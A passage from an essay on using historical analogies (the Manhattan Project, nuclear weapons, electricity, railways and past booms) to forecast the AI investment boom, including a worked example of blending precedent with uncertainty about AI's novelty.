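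Tooze argues that the race to build advanced AI differs from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because private fortunes, debt and financial engineering drive the AI race. He cites a colleague's observation that the government could have ended the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash. Stopping the AI boom would be much harder, so anyone who relied on the comparison would overestimate how easily governments could slow AI down.

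He was writing about war and politics, but much of his argument also applies to technology hype. The microwave comparison reassures people who fear for their jobs, and the electricity comparison leads them to think they have time. The hype cycle leads disappointed buyers to expect a recovery, and the railway comparison leads them to expect that something useful will survive the losses.

Parallels can also alarm people. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that scholars who compare AI to nuclear weapons often do so as a warning. One of them uses security breaches at the Manhattan Project to argue against relying on secrecy to keep AI safe. The review also reports that the analogy is limited because nobody can calculate a base rate from a single nuclear age, which supports Tooze.

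Tooze's own argument also depends on a comparison, because he identified what is new about the AI race by comparing it with the Manhattan Project and noticing that the money was different. Without looking at past cases, he could not have told which features of AI were new.

Without past cases, a forecaster has little to rely on besides the promoters' claims. Measured trends, such as test scores, can replace those claims for some questions, but no such trend shows whether lenders will get their money back. The most detailed forecasts come from companies that are trying to raise money. Past cases were not produced to sell AI, so they can serve as a check on those forecasts, though an imperfect one.

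Forecasters can also allow for novelty without discarding history. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that past booms are a fair guide to AI, and that they imply a 40% chance of a crash. In the other 20% of cases, she thinks the chance of a crash could be anything from zero to 100%. Her overall estimate is then between 32% (0.8 × 0.4) and 52% (0.32 + 0.2). Taking Tooze's objection seriously makes her forecast less precise, but she can still rule out near-certainty in either direction. The range widens if she thinks it more likely that AI has no precedent.

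*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that although fears that writing, printing and calculators would weaken people's minds mostly proved wrong, this doesn't prove that today's fears about AI are false. It also argues that anyone who thinks AI is different has to point to a specific difference. The difference it proposes is that earlier tools stored or passed on the results of human reasoning, while AI agents can do some of the reasoning themselves. For the forecasts discussed here, this matters most to the comparison with electricity, since agents may do part of the reorganising that motors left to people.
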